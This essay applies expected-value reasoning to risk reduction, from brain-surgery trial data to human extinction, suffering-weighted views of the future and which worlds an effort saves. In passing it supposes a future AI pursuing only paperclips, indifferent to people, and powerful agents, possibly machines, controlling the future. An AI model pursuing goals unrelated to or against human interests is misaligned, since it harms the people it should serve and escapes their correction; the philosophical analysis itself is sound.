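# When Success Can Make Things Worse: Expected Value and Efforts to Reduce Risk

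## How raising the chance of an outcome can do harm

Reducing a risk makes some disaster less likely, but whether that does any good depends on what happens instead, which may also be bad. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to calculate when such an effort helps, makes little difference or does harm. Philosophers have applied this calculation mostly to human extinction, for which no outcome data exist. The problem is easier to see in medicine, where there are data.

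### A life-saving operation

After a severe head injury, the brain can swell until the pressure inside the skull kills the patient. If drugs and other early measures fail, surgeons can remove a large piece of skull to make room for the swelling. The RESCUEicp trial compared this operation with continued medical treatment, including barbiturates, in 408 patients. Relias Media's *RESCUEicp*, a summary for clinicians, reports how the two groups were doing after six months.

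| State after six months | Surgery | Medical treatment | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 26.9% | 48.9% | −22.0 |
| Vegetative state | 8.5% | 2.1% | +6.4 |
| Dependent on others for care | 21.9% | 14.4% | +7.5 |
| Independent at home only | 15.4% | 8.0% | +7.4 |
| Moderate disability | 23.4% | 19.7% | +3.7 |
| Good recovery | 4.0% | 6.9% | −2.9 |

For every 100 patients, surgery left 22 more alive, about six of them in a vegetative state. Some critics concluded that the operation only adds to the number of people with serious disabilities, and that surgeons should not use it. The investigators replied that patients and their families should decide which outcomes are acceptable. Relias Media reports that the share of extra survivors with a favourable outcome (at least independent at home) rose from 36% at six months to 59% at twelve. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Cambridge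 study shapes advice on brain surgery* reports 21 extra survivors per 100 patients at two years. Six were dependent, seven were independent at home and eight were independent outside it.

Lazaridis (2020), in *Deciding Under Uncertainty*, applies the same six-month results to patients with different values. A patient who wants above all to stay alive should have surgery. So should one who would be content to manage alone at home but need help outside. A patient who cares only about full independence has roughly the same chance of it with surgery or barbiturates. If that patient also considers a dependent life worse than death, barbiturates are the better choice because they leave fewer patients dependent.

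Adrenaline for cardiac arrest poses a similar problem. *A Narrative Review of Drug Therapy in Adult and Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial with more than 8,000 patients in which 3.2% of those who received adrenaline were alive after 30 days, against 2.4% of those who received a placebo. Among the survivors, 39 of 126 in the adrenaline group had severe neurological impairment, against 16 of 90 in the placebo group. The researchers lost track of 20 survivors in the adrenaline group and 29 in the placebo group, so the impairment figures are less reliable than the survival figures.

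### Expected value and the counterfactual

Lazaridis's method uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of a result worth 100 and a 20% chance of a result worth −300. Its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions between the values affect the choice. On this measure, a sure 20 is as good as an even chance of 40 or nothing.

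The value of an effort is the expected value with it minus the expected value without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the effort. About 73 in 100 surgical patients were alive at six months, but about 51 in 100 would have been alive with medical treatment, so the operation added about 22 survivors per 100 patients, for better or worse. The effort's sign is positive if the difference in expected value is above zero and negative if it is below.

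*Survival* here means that the disaster does not happen, so it covers the vegetative state as well as the good recovery. The *fallback outcome* is what happens if the disaster does occur, and its value is X. People often set X at zero for death or extinction, but that is a judgement about the particular case. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a response to an essay that had found such work positive in expectation, points out that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how the extinction would come about. A catastrophe that ended all life would also end the suffering of wild animals, while one that killed only people could leave that suffering in place. Anyone who gives this suffering much weight will assign the two disasters different values of X.

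### The basic formula

Let p be the probability of survival without the effort. If survival occurs, the future is good with probability q and has the value G; otherwise it is bad and has the value −B, where B is the size of the loss. The expected value without the effort is

p × (qG − (1−q)B) + (1−p) × X.

An effort that raises the chance of survival by d replaces p with p + d. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves

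**value of the effort = d × (qG − (1−q)B − X).**

The starting probability p has dropped out. The bracket is the value of survival, good and bad futures together, less the value of the fallback. Since d is positive, the sign depends on the bracket alone, and a more effective version of a harmful effort does more harm. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for q gives the break-even probability:

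**q\* = (B + X) / (G + B).**

Above q\* the effort helps, and below it the effort does harm.

For example, if G is 100, B is 300 and X is zero, then q\* is 300/400, or 75%. The table shows the value of an effort that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point.

| Chance that the future is good (q) | Value of survival | Value of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | −1.0 |
| 70% | −20 | −0.2 |
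| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +20 | +0.2 |
| 100% | +100 | +1.0 |

Raising q from 70% to 80% turns a harmful effort into one that helps by the same amount. The break-even point also depends on the fallback, X. If X is 20, the break-even point rises to 80%, because the disaster is less bad relative to survival. If X is −100, it falls to 50%.

When G and B are equal and X is zero, q\* is one half, so the rule is simply to check whether the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. People tend to use this test in other cases too, where it can mislead. At q = 70% in the example, the good future is more than twice as likely as the bad one, yet the effort does harm because the bad future is three times as bad as the good one is good. With X at zero, the odds of a good future have to exceed the ratio of B to G, which is three to one here. The test can also lead people to reject a worthwhile effort.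 If B were only 25, the break-even point would be 20%, and an effort could be worth making even though the future would probably be bad.

The formula also applies to the operation if we sort the extra survivors into just two groups, favourable and unfavourable. Suppose a family counts death as zero and regards an unfavourable survival as exactly as bad as a favourable one is good. The break-even point is then a favourable outcome for 50% of the extra survivors, however many lives the operation saves. By the family's standard, the operation does harm on the six-month figure of 36% and helps on the twelve-month figure of 59%.

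Doctors have a version of the same calculation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the treatment threshold of Pauker and Kassirer, which applies when a doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease and no further test is available. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + benefit/harm),

where the benefit is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease, and the harm is what it costs a patient who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Put G − X for the benefit and B + X for the harm, and the expression becomes q\*.

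Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's values to the model. Anticoagulants, for instance, prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, and a patient who gives bleeding twice the weight has a threshold twice as high. They also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the value. The same applies to q, G and B, so a fear that the future will go badly should be counted in q and should not also lower G.

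### Enlarging and redirecting

The formula describes an effort that raises the chance of survival without changing q, the chance that the future is good if humanity survives. When q is 80%, raising the chance of survival by one point raises the chance of a good future by 0.8 points and the chance of a bad one by 0.2. Pettigrew (2022) uses this point in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* to argue that an attempt to secure a long and happy future also raises the chance of a long and miserable one, because it may make the future long without making it happy.

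Such efforts can be called *enlarging*. Besides survival, they include economic growth and expansion into space, if these scale up the future without changing its character. If growth makes both G and B 10% larger, its value is p × 0.1 × (qG − (1−q)B). With p at 90% and the values from the example, that is +1.8 when q is 80% and −1.8 when q is 70%. Whether an enlarging effort has positive or negative expected value depends on all the possible futures, including unlikely ones if they are good or bad enough. For this reason the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, holds that prioritising extinction risk depends on assuming that human survival and interstellar colonisation have a highly positive expected value.

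*Redirecting* efforts move probability from bad futures to good ones. If an effort raises q by r and leaves the chance of survival alone, its value is

p × r × (G + B).

Every term in this expression is positive, and neither q nor X appears in it, so the direct effect is good whatever the odds. In the example, with p at 90%, raising q by one percentage point is worth 3.6. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate on these priorities, one participant judged the value of the future given survival to be positive, "but not robustly so", and was more confident in the value of improving that future, provided that people can improve it.

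That proviso matters because an effort that is certain to do good may still do only a little. If q is 95%, a redirecting effort that raises q by only a tenth of a point is worth 0.36, while one extra point of survival is worth 0.8.

Many real efforts do some of both. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, count catastrophe as zero and divide an action's value into two parts. The first is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value the future would have had anyway. The second is the new probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the future's value. In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. That government would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making all future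 civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the added safety adds 1 and the loss of quality subtracts 5, for a total of −4. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". The future is still good in this example, and the harm comes entirely from the effort making it less valuable.

### "Minimize existential risk"

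The best-known simplification in this field comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2003 he argued that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing can adopt a simpler aim: "Minimize existential risk!" This is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Bostrom reasoned that a civilisation that spread through space could contain so many lives, over so long a time, that even a slight change in its chance of existing would outweigh nearly everything else. He has also proposed a related rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which an altruist should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

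In the formula, the simplification is sound for extinction if B and X are both zero. The break-even probability is then also zero, so any reduction in the risk helps as long as there is some chance of a good future. Bostrom's 2003 calculation came close to this case because he assumed that future lives would be worth living. MacAskill and Assadi call the supporting assumption Dichotomy, which holds that futures fall into two clusters, one near worthless and the other very good, and that no action can produce anything outside them. They reject it, arguing that a permanent dictator could create a society of almost any value, and that different groups might divide the resources of space and put them to better and worse uses. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) challenges the 2003 maxim directly, arguing that the worlds a particular effort saves may differ from the average.

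Large bad futures also create a problem for Maxipok. Suppose q is again 70% and the bad future is permanent, which makes it an existential catastrophe too. An effort that cuts extinction risk by one point raises the chance of a good future by 0.7 points and that of a bad one by 0.3. Total existential risk falls by 0.7 points, so a follower of Maxipok would support the effort, even though its expected value is still −0.2. Maxipok puts extinction and a future far worse than extinction in one category, so it doesn't account for the harm of replacing one with the other.

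Bostrom (2014) acknowledged the exception in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. He described Maxipok as a rule of thumb at best, and said that anyone who saw a big risk of "some hell scenario" might accept slightly more existential risk to make that scenario less likely. So the disagreement is more about how often exceptions arise in real decisions than about whether they exist.

### Conditions on the formula

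The formula makes five simplifying assumptions. First, q is the same for every case of survival, including those the effort brings about. (This is already false for the operation: at six months, about 59% of all surgical survivors had a favourable outcome, against 36% of the extra survivors.) Second, there is only one disaster, so no later one can undo the gain. Third, the effort either averts that disaster or changes nothing. Fourth, other people do not respond by taking more risks or cutting back their own precautions. Fifth, whoever does the calculation knows the probabilities. Any of these assumptions can be false, and that can be enough to change the sign of the result.

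## Whether the future being protected is good on balance

An effort to avert human extinction helps only if survival is worth more than the fallback outcome. Surgeons can check this for their patients by following up with them, but nobody can observe humanity's long-run future, so people estimate G, B and q by argument. They reason from what lives are like now, how people use power, and how much suffering should count against happiness. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh suffering, which better forecasts would not settle.

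Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, defines the value to be estimated by comparing a world in which humanity survives past some date with a world that has the same history but in which humanity dies out by then. The comparison counts every being whose interests matter, including animals and any digital minds that may come to exist. The world in which humanity survives should be one without the threatened catastrophe, rather than one the catastrophe has nearly destroyed. Similarly, if a bus kills a young woman, we judge the loss by the life she would have had without the collision, not by the few painful weeks she might have had if the bus had hit her less hard.

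Philosophers' answers vary widely. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that our descendants might make the future very good. David Benatar has argued that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably continue to.

### Extrapolating from the present

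Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a detailed case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up welfare across all beings, so each extra happy life makes the world better and each extra miserable one makes it worse. They also hold that nearly all the expected value and disvalue lies in futures where humans or their successors settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

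Brauner and Grosse-Holz's first method is to imagine humanity spreading through space much as it is today, along with its animals. Human lives seem to be good on average. Most people report being fairly content, and in one American study that asked people about their mood during the day, average happiness was 65 out of 100. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz caution that people may value their lives for reasons other than how they feel, and that the suffering of the worst off may be intense enough to outweigh the happiness of the majority.

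The outlook is worse for farmed animals. About 93% of them live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives worse than no life at all. Moral change or cheaper substitutes may end factory farming, although meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. Wild animals are the most numerous group and the hardest to assess. Insects and spiders alone outnumber people by between 100 million and 10 billion to one. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die painful deaths soon after birth, but it is unclear how much these animals feel.

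Brauner and Grosse-Holz combined these judgements in a mathematical model. If each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, the expected value of settling space in the model is positive, because human happiness outweighs the suffering of wild animals. If welfare counts in proportion to the square root of that number, the expected value is negative, because the suffering outweighs the happiness.

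Insects count for much more if animals are weighted by the square root of their neuron count instead of the count itself. Suppose an insect has a millionth as many neurons as a person. By neuron count, a million of these insects together weigh as much as one person. By the square root, each insect weighs a thousandth of a person, so a million weigh as much as a thousand people. If the insects' lives are bad, the choice of rule can decide whether the future is good on balance, and we can't learn which rule is right by observing insects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that other inputs could also flip the result, such as the future ratio of insects to people and the chance that people will one day improve the lives of wild animals. They conclude that extrapolation leaves it unclear whether the future's value is positive or negative.

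The answer also depends on whether humanity stays on Earth. Here, humanity's main effect on wild animals has been to reduce their numbers by destroying habitat. Someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives could therefore welcome human survival on Earth and still fear the spread of wildlife to other planets.

### What powerful agents would want

Extrapolation assumes that a civilisation able to cross space would still resemble ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore turn to a more general argument about whoever controls the future, whether humans, their descendants or machines.

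The argument starts from the premise that future agents will probably have tools that let them shape the world largely as they wish, so the value of the future depends on what they want. Their wishes could match what we would want after careful reflection, be unrelated to it, or be its exact opposite. Agents who reflect on morality, with more knowledge and time than we have, should come to agree with us at least partly. Agents who do not reflect may drift towards almost any goal, but far more goals are unrelated to ours than opposed to them. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and so has no interest in making people either happy or miserable.

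It follows that agents will spend more resources on creating what we find good than on creating what we find bad. This matters because a mind designed to be as happy as possible could contain far more happiness, for the same resources, than a mind designed for some other task would contain as a by-product. The same is true of misery, but few agents would want to produce misery for its own sake.

In the formula, this is mainly a claim that G is much larger than B. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they need not believe that most futures will be good. They expect the good futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. If G is ten times B and extinction counts as zero, the break-even probability is 9%.

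The weak point is unintended harm. Slave owners wanted cheap labour and factory farmers want cheap meat, and in both cases the suffering was a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge these cases, and accept that future agents might create vast numbers of sentient digital workers and care little about them. They reply that even slight concern for such workers would do much to prevent their suffering, and that a designed mind might lack the bias towards pain that evolution gave animals. One injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any one meal can increase it, so pain may have evolved to be more intense than pleasure.

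Participants in *Discussion Thread* argued over the same point. One took factory farming and slavery as the best guides to how people would treat useful digital minds. Another replied that animals and slaves suffer because they are badly suited to what their owners demand, whereas an engineer could design a machine that enjoys its work. This reply answers the worry only if happiness makes a machine work better, or if the designer cares whether the machine is happy and can tell, and nobody has shown either.

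Agents with good values also might not be in control. Competition may favour groups that spread fastest, whatever the quality of the lives they create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Paul Christiano's suggestion that competition will instead favour patience, since an altruist who plans far ahead can gather resources now and do good with them later. But an agent that wanted only to make paperclips could be just as patient, so the suggestion shows only that altruists need not lose. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today and doubts that they will have much more in the far future.

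Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the expected value of settling space is positive on the majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of views on which welfare matters, and negative on views that focus strongly on suffering.

### Whether good futures are harder to reach

Another objection is that a very good future requires many things at once, while a very bad one may require only intense pain. Many people who hope for a great future want freedom, variety, knowledge and real relationships as well as pleasure, and would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them pleasant illusions. If a very good future needs five such things, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of getting all five is only 33%. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has made a similar comparison, in which a world of mindless pleasure would be only modestly good but a world of intense physical pain would be terrible.

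This weakens the argument from deliberate effort, because agents would need to aim for a much narrower range of outcomes. They might also need far more resources to produce a unit of value than a careless civilisation needs to produce a unit of suffering.

However, the 33% is not an estimate of q. The conditions are probably linked, since a society that thinks carefully enough to protect freedom may protect knowledge and friendship too. A future that lacks one of them may also be less good without being bad. It is bad only if its suffering outweighs its remaining value, so the objection needs a separate reason to expect that much suffering. The objection is weak against someone who thinks happiness is good in itself, because happiness is then as simple a target as pain. Those who accept the objection should count the difficulty in q or in G, but not in both.

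### How much weight suffering has

The calculations so far have given suffering and happiness equal weight. A suffering-focused view gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and the table shows how this changes the break-even probability in three cases. In all three, the bad future contains 100 units of suffering and extinction counts as zero. The good future contains 100 units of happiness in the first case and 1,000 in the second. In the third, it contains 1,100 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, so its total is also 1,000 when both have equal weight.

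| Weight on suffering | Good future: 100 happiness | Good future: 1,000 happiness | Good future: 1,100 happiness, 100 suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 91% |

If the good future is ten times as large as the bad one and free of suffering, the break-even point is 50% even when suffering gets a tenfold weight. But a good future on a vast scale would probably contain some suffering, and the weight applies to that too. In the last column, one unit of suffering for every eleven of happiness raises the break-even point to 91% at the same tenfold weight. With any weight above 11, this future counts as bad overall, and survival does harm no matter how likely this future is compared with the bad one. Anyone who gives suffering a large weight therefore needs to consider how much of it the good futures contain, as well as how likely the bad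 ones are.

The fallback outcome matters just as much. If human extinction would leave 50 units of animal suffering and suffering has a weight of 10, X becomes −500 and the break-even point in the last column falls from 91% to 45%. Giving suffering more weight counts against survival only to the extent that survival would involve more suffering than extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that survival might even reduce suffering overall, because future agents could find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. They make what they call wild guesses that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, and that agents would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving the harm they found. They also assume that agents spend 40 times as much on doing good as on deliberately doing harm. On these figures, about 5% of altruistic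 resources would be expected to go to relieving existing suffering, and an amount equal to 2.5% of them would go to creating new suffering.

The result depends on the ratio of 40 to one. At 21 to one the two effects cancel, and at ten to one the agents create more than twice as much suffering as they relieve. A ratio of 40 to one may also be too generous if well-meaning agents increase suffering by mistake, for instance by filling new planets with wildlife because they value life and nature. The estimate also leaves out accidental harm, since it assumes that what agents do for their own benefit doesn't affect suffering elsewhere.

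### Suffering that happiness cannot offset

Some people reject any fixed rate of exchange between suffering and happiness, partly because of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one hypothetical world, 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100, and nobody suffers, so total welfare is 1 trillion. In another, 20 billion people live in torment, each life worth −100, alongside 4 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth 1. The second world's total is 2 trillion, so anyone who simply adds up welfare must call it better.

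The problem remains even if suffering is given more weight. If suffering counts ten times as much, the tormented lives count for −20 trillion, but 22 trillion barely good lives would again bring the total to 2 trillion. One can avoid the conclusion by holding that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness makes up for it.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives that view from two premises that many people find plausible, together with three general principles. The torture premise is that some number of lives of extreme agony is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living. The outweighing premise is that enough lives just barely not worth living can outweigh any number of good lives. The three principles are that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least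 as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of barely bad lives. Adding further copies of each, we find that two tortured lives are no worse than 2k barely bad ones, three no worse than 3k, and so on. Eventually this contradicts the torture premise. So even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
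2. Take any population of happy people. By the outweighing premise, some number of barely bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy people too.

The conclusion is that adding nobody to the world would be better than adding any number of blissful lives along with one sufficiently terrible life. Since the future will almost certainly contain some terrible lives, this seems to imply that it would be better if no one else were ever born. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, but uses the argument to find out what we would have to give up to avoid it.

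Dropping the general principles does little to avoid the conclusion. Mogensen cannot take seriously giving up consistency. If people unaffected by a choice could change the ranking, then the lives of ancient Egyptians might bear on whether we should have children today. It is more plausible that we cannot rank every pair of populations, but a weaker version of the conclusion would survive, in which some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Suppose that number is 10 billion. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10 billion billion billion, so to keep the expected number of tortured lives under 10 billion, each person's chance of having such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion.

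The remaining option is to reject one of the premises. Rejecting the torture premise outright means accepting that 10 billion people in unrelieved agony could be better than a vast crowd of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living. Many people find this as hard to believe as the conclusion it avoids, although some philosophers do not see a problem. Anyone who rejects the outweighing premise must hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. On one such theory, each life has two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for minor pleasures and pains, and the minor scores are compared only when the deep ones are equal.

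Whether the outweighing premise is true affects how we judge the world as it is. Roughly 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and a cod may produce a million young, nearly all of which die early. Mogensen thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that most sentient animals have lives not worth living, but also thinks these lives may be only slightly bad because they are so short and the animals' minds are so simple. The number of such lives could still make the world bad on balance if the premise is true, while the best human lives might make it good if the premise is false.

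Defenders of the view that some suffering cannot be offset often appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen doubts that the story supports them. He thinks readers object to the city using the child, and that the objection fades if the child lives in a distant country and it just happens that helping the child would end the city's happiness. Other intuitions are also open to doubt. People may undervalue enormous amounts of happiness because they cannot picture them. They may also overvalue life, because evolution favours creatures that think life is worth its pains, whether or not they are right.

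The view is also hard to combine with expected value. If no finite number can express how bad the worst lives are, then the smallest chance of one such life seems to outweigh any benefit, however large and certain. Having a child or building a hospital would then be wrong if it raised that chance at all. A defender can ignore tiny probabilities or use some other rule for risk, but then needs to say where the cutoff is. The argument is more useful as a reason to doubt that the value of lives can simply be added up than as a source of values for the expected value formula.

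### Human extinction and other suffering

Even the strictest suffering-focused view does not automatically favour human extinction. Negative utilitarianism holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, regardless of how much happiness each contains. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian should want to use a weapon that killed all humans painlessly. In his 2023 report, Mogensen points out that other animals would still suffer. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related species. Negative utilitarianism favours the end of all beings that can suffer, but it favours a human extinction that spares other animals only if that would reduce total suffering.

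Mogensen makes a similar point about the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable person makes the world worse while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Critics say that this favours extinction, because some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing. He answers with three small worlds:

- In the first world, one person has a life worth 5.
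- The second adds two people with lives worth 1 each. Both lives are worth living, so the second world is not worse than the first.
- The third has the same three people, with lives worth 5, −1 and 5. One of the added people loses 2 and the other gains 4, so the third world is plausibly better than the second.

If the first world were better than the third, it would also be better than the second, which the asymmetry rules out. So the first world is not better than the third, even though the third contains a life not worth living. The critics assumed that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, but anyone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to reject that assumption.

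The same reasoning makes it hard to argue that survival is better. If adding happy people can neutralise something bad, it can also neutralise something good, such as a gain to people who already exist. On this view, it may be that neither survival nor extinction is better.

### What people in the debate believe

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a week of debate on these priorities. In *Announcing*, the post that introduced it, the organiser asked whether the next person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. "We" meant all intelligent life from Earth, including AI. Any Forum user could mark a position on a scale on the front page and add a comment. Because participants were self-selected from a community that already took extinction risk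 unusually seriously, their views are no guide to public or expert opinion.

Participants in *Discussion Thread* disagreed about whether the future would be good on balance. One thought it was negative on average and that reducing extinction risk therefore "just multiplies its negative EV". Another expected it to be positive because advanced AI would solve many problems, perhaps including how to grow meat without animals, but feared that futures with digital minds could contain great suffering. A third put the value of preventing extinction close to zero, since digital minds might flourish or suffer and neither seemed clearly more likely. Several said they did not know. One would have given preventing extinction more priority if factory farming had stopped and humanity were taking serious steps to help wild animals.

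A voter's position on the scale is weak evidence of their estimate of q, since an optimist and a pessimist could vote the same way for other reasons. Many who favoured work on extinction saw no reliable way to improve the far future. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that long-term trajectories are too complex, and the evidence too thin, for efforts to improve them to compete. One participant preferred to work on improving the future because they put the chance of all intelligent life, including AI, going extinct this century at only about 1%. Others ignored or questioned the definition of extinction, under which a world where AI had replaced humanity sometimes counted as survival.

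In the comments, people who have thought about the question disagree about whether the future's value is positive or negative, and about how large it is. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) goes further and argues that we may know nothing about the future's value.

### Why pessimists do not try to raise the risk

If reducing extinction risk has negative expected value, raising it seems to have positive expected value. One participant in *Discussion Thread* asked another, who thought the future was bad, why not work to increase the risk. The second replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. A third added that a pessimist can argue against spending money on reducing extinction risk without breaking any such rule.

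The value of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone may do. Mogensen notes that even the view that some suffering cannot be offset is only a way of ranking populations. Someone can hold it and still think that killing people is wrong, or that we have reason to preserve humanity whatever the total of happiness and suffering. Pessimists who judge acts only by their results also have reasons not to try to bring about human extinction.

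The first is cooperation. Most people want humanity to survive and would resist anyone who tried to end it. A group known for trying would discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering, including those who want better treatment of farmed animals or protection for digital minds. Many people who are optimistic about the future would support that work, so pessimists have much more to gain by cooperating with them.

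Moral uncertainty also counts against such attempts. Suppose a pessimist gives 60% credence to a suffering-focused view on which survival is worth −50, and 40% to a view on which it is worth +100. The expected value of survival is then +10, even though survival is bad on the view this person thinks more likely. The calculation assumes that both views can be measured on one scale, and the result depends on the values chosen. If survival were worth −100 on the suffering-focused view, the expected value would be −20, and an optimist who gave that view some credence would also have to lower their estimate. Uncertainty therefore does not show that survival is good, but a pessimist who caused extinction and was wrong could never reverse it.

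A catastrophe that people survive could also make the future worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that epidemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might develop dangerous technology in a race for scarce resources, or adopt crueller values. Suppose a pessimist values the future at −20 now, but at −60 after such a catastrophe. An act that made extinction one percentage point more likely would gain 0.2 by this standard. If it also made such a catastrophe ten points more likely, that would lose 4.

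It is uncertain how much lasting damage a collapse would do. Christiano, for example, thinks a civilisation that rebuilt itself would recover most of its capacity to do good. A collapse might also delay space settlement, and some pessimists would welcome that delay. Still, the immediate suffering would be enormous, and a pessimist would need great confidence in a long chain of guesses to count the collapse as progress.

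Brauner and Grosse-Holz collected the views of several writers who focus on suffering. Lukas Gloor considers most work on extinction risk unpromising from this perspective, and some of it possibly harmful, but makes an exception for work on giving AI the right goals. David Pearce points out that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of other animals, and sees no ethical use in contemplating the destruction of civilisation. Tomasik does not support efforts to reduce extinction risks from causes other than AI, and recommends projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

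In the terms used earlier, these writers mostly prefer redirecting efforts to enlarging ones. The value of a redirecting effort rises with G + B, and giving suffering more weight makes B larger. If the good future contains no suffering, the extra weight doesn't change G, so a redirecting effort is worth more to a pessimist who gives suffering more weight.

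## Why the cases that are saved may be worse than average

The calculations so far have treated every surviving world as equally likely to go well. But an effort to reduce a risk makes a difference only where the disaster would otherwise have happened, and worlds that come close to disaster may have other problems. The worlds an effort saves can therefore be worse than the average surviving world, and can even be bad when the average is good.

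### Asteroids and wars

Philip Trammell drew attention to the problem in *Which World Gets Saved* with the example of human violence. Perhaps violence will keep declining until people live in peace for good. Or perhaps people will always be prone to outbreaks of rage, and the best we can hope for is one world war per century. Suppose the future will be very good if people can become peaceful and very bad if they can't.

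An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so deflecting asteroids saves average worlds. Preventing a war that would kill everyone mostly saves violent worlds, because such wars are much more likely there. Someone who thinks people can probably become peaceful might therefore support asteroid defence but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Trammell suggests that, for this person, the risk of war acts like a fuse, ending violent worlds before something worse happens.

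The point also matters to people who think the future will be good either way. If a peaceful future is better than a violent one, a donor should value a one-percentage-point cut in asteroid risk more than the same cut in the risk of war.

A commenter on the post applied the same reasoning to bioterrorism. If a programme against biological weapons prevented human extinction, then somebody was willing and able to cause it. Such people would be more common in that world than we now think, so it might be better to fund measures that work against attackers with any kind of weapon.

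The cases an effort saves can also be better than average. Another commenter proposed widening the range of beings people care about. Trammell replied that this would reduce the risk of war only if it first made people kinder, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones.

### The general formula

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as one in which people are permanently violent. P(s) is the probability of that state, d(s) is how far the effort reduces the risk of disaster in it, and V(s) is the value of its future if humanity survives. With extinction at zero,

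**value of the effort = Σ P(s) × d(s) × V(s),**

where Σ means that we add up the results for every state. If the fallback outcome is not zero, we subtract its value in each state from V(s).

Dividing this sum by the average reduction in risk, Σ P(s) × d(s), gives the conditional value, which here is the expected value of the future given that the effort averted a disaster. We can also write the formula as

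value of the effort = (average d × average V) + covariance of d and V.

The covariance is positive if d and V tend to be high in the same states, and negative if d tends to be high where V is low. It is zero if the effort removes the same amount of risk in every state, or if every state has an equally valuable future. In either case, it is safe to use the average future.

### A well-run world and a badly run one

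In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell use a model that multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive. They express value as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, with extinction at zero. In their numerical example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
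|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |

Imagine 1,000 such worlds, 500 of each kind. Without preventive effort, a catastrophe would happen in 10 of the well-run worlds and 190 of the badly run ones. If we learn that our effort averted a catastrophe, the chance that our world is badly run is therefore 190 in 200, or 95%. The expected value of its future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. An extra percentage point of survival probability is therefore worth about a fifth of what it would be worth at the 10% average.

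The gap is larger if we start from the worlds that survive without help. That group contains 490 well-run worlds and 310 badly run ones, and their average value is 12%. Badly run worlds are more likely to destroy themselves, so the survivors are better than average and the worlds that need saving are worse.

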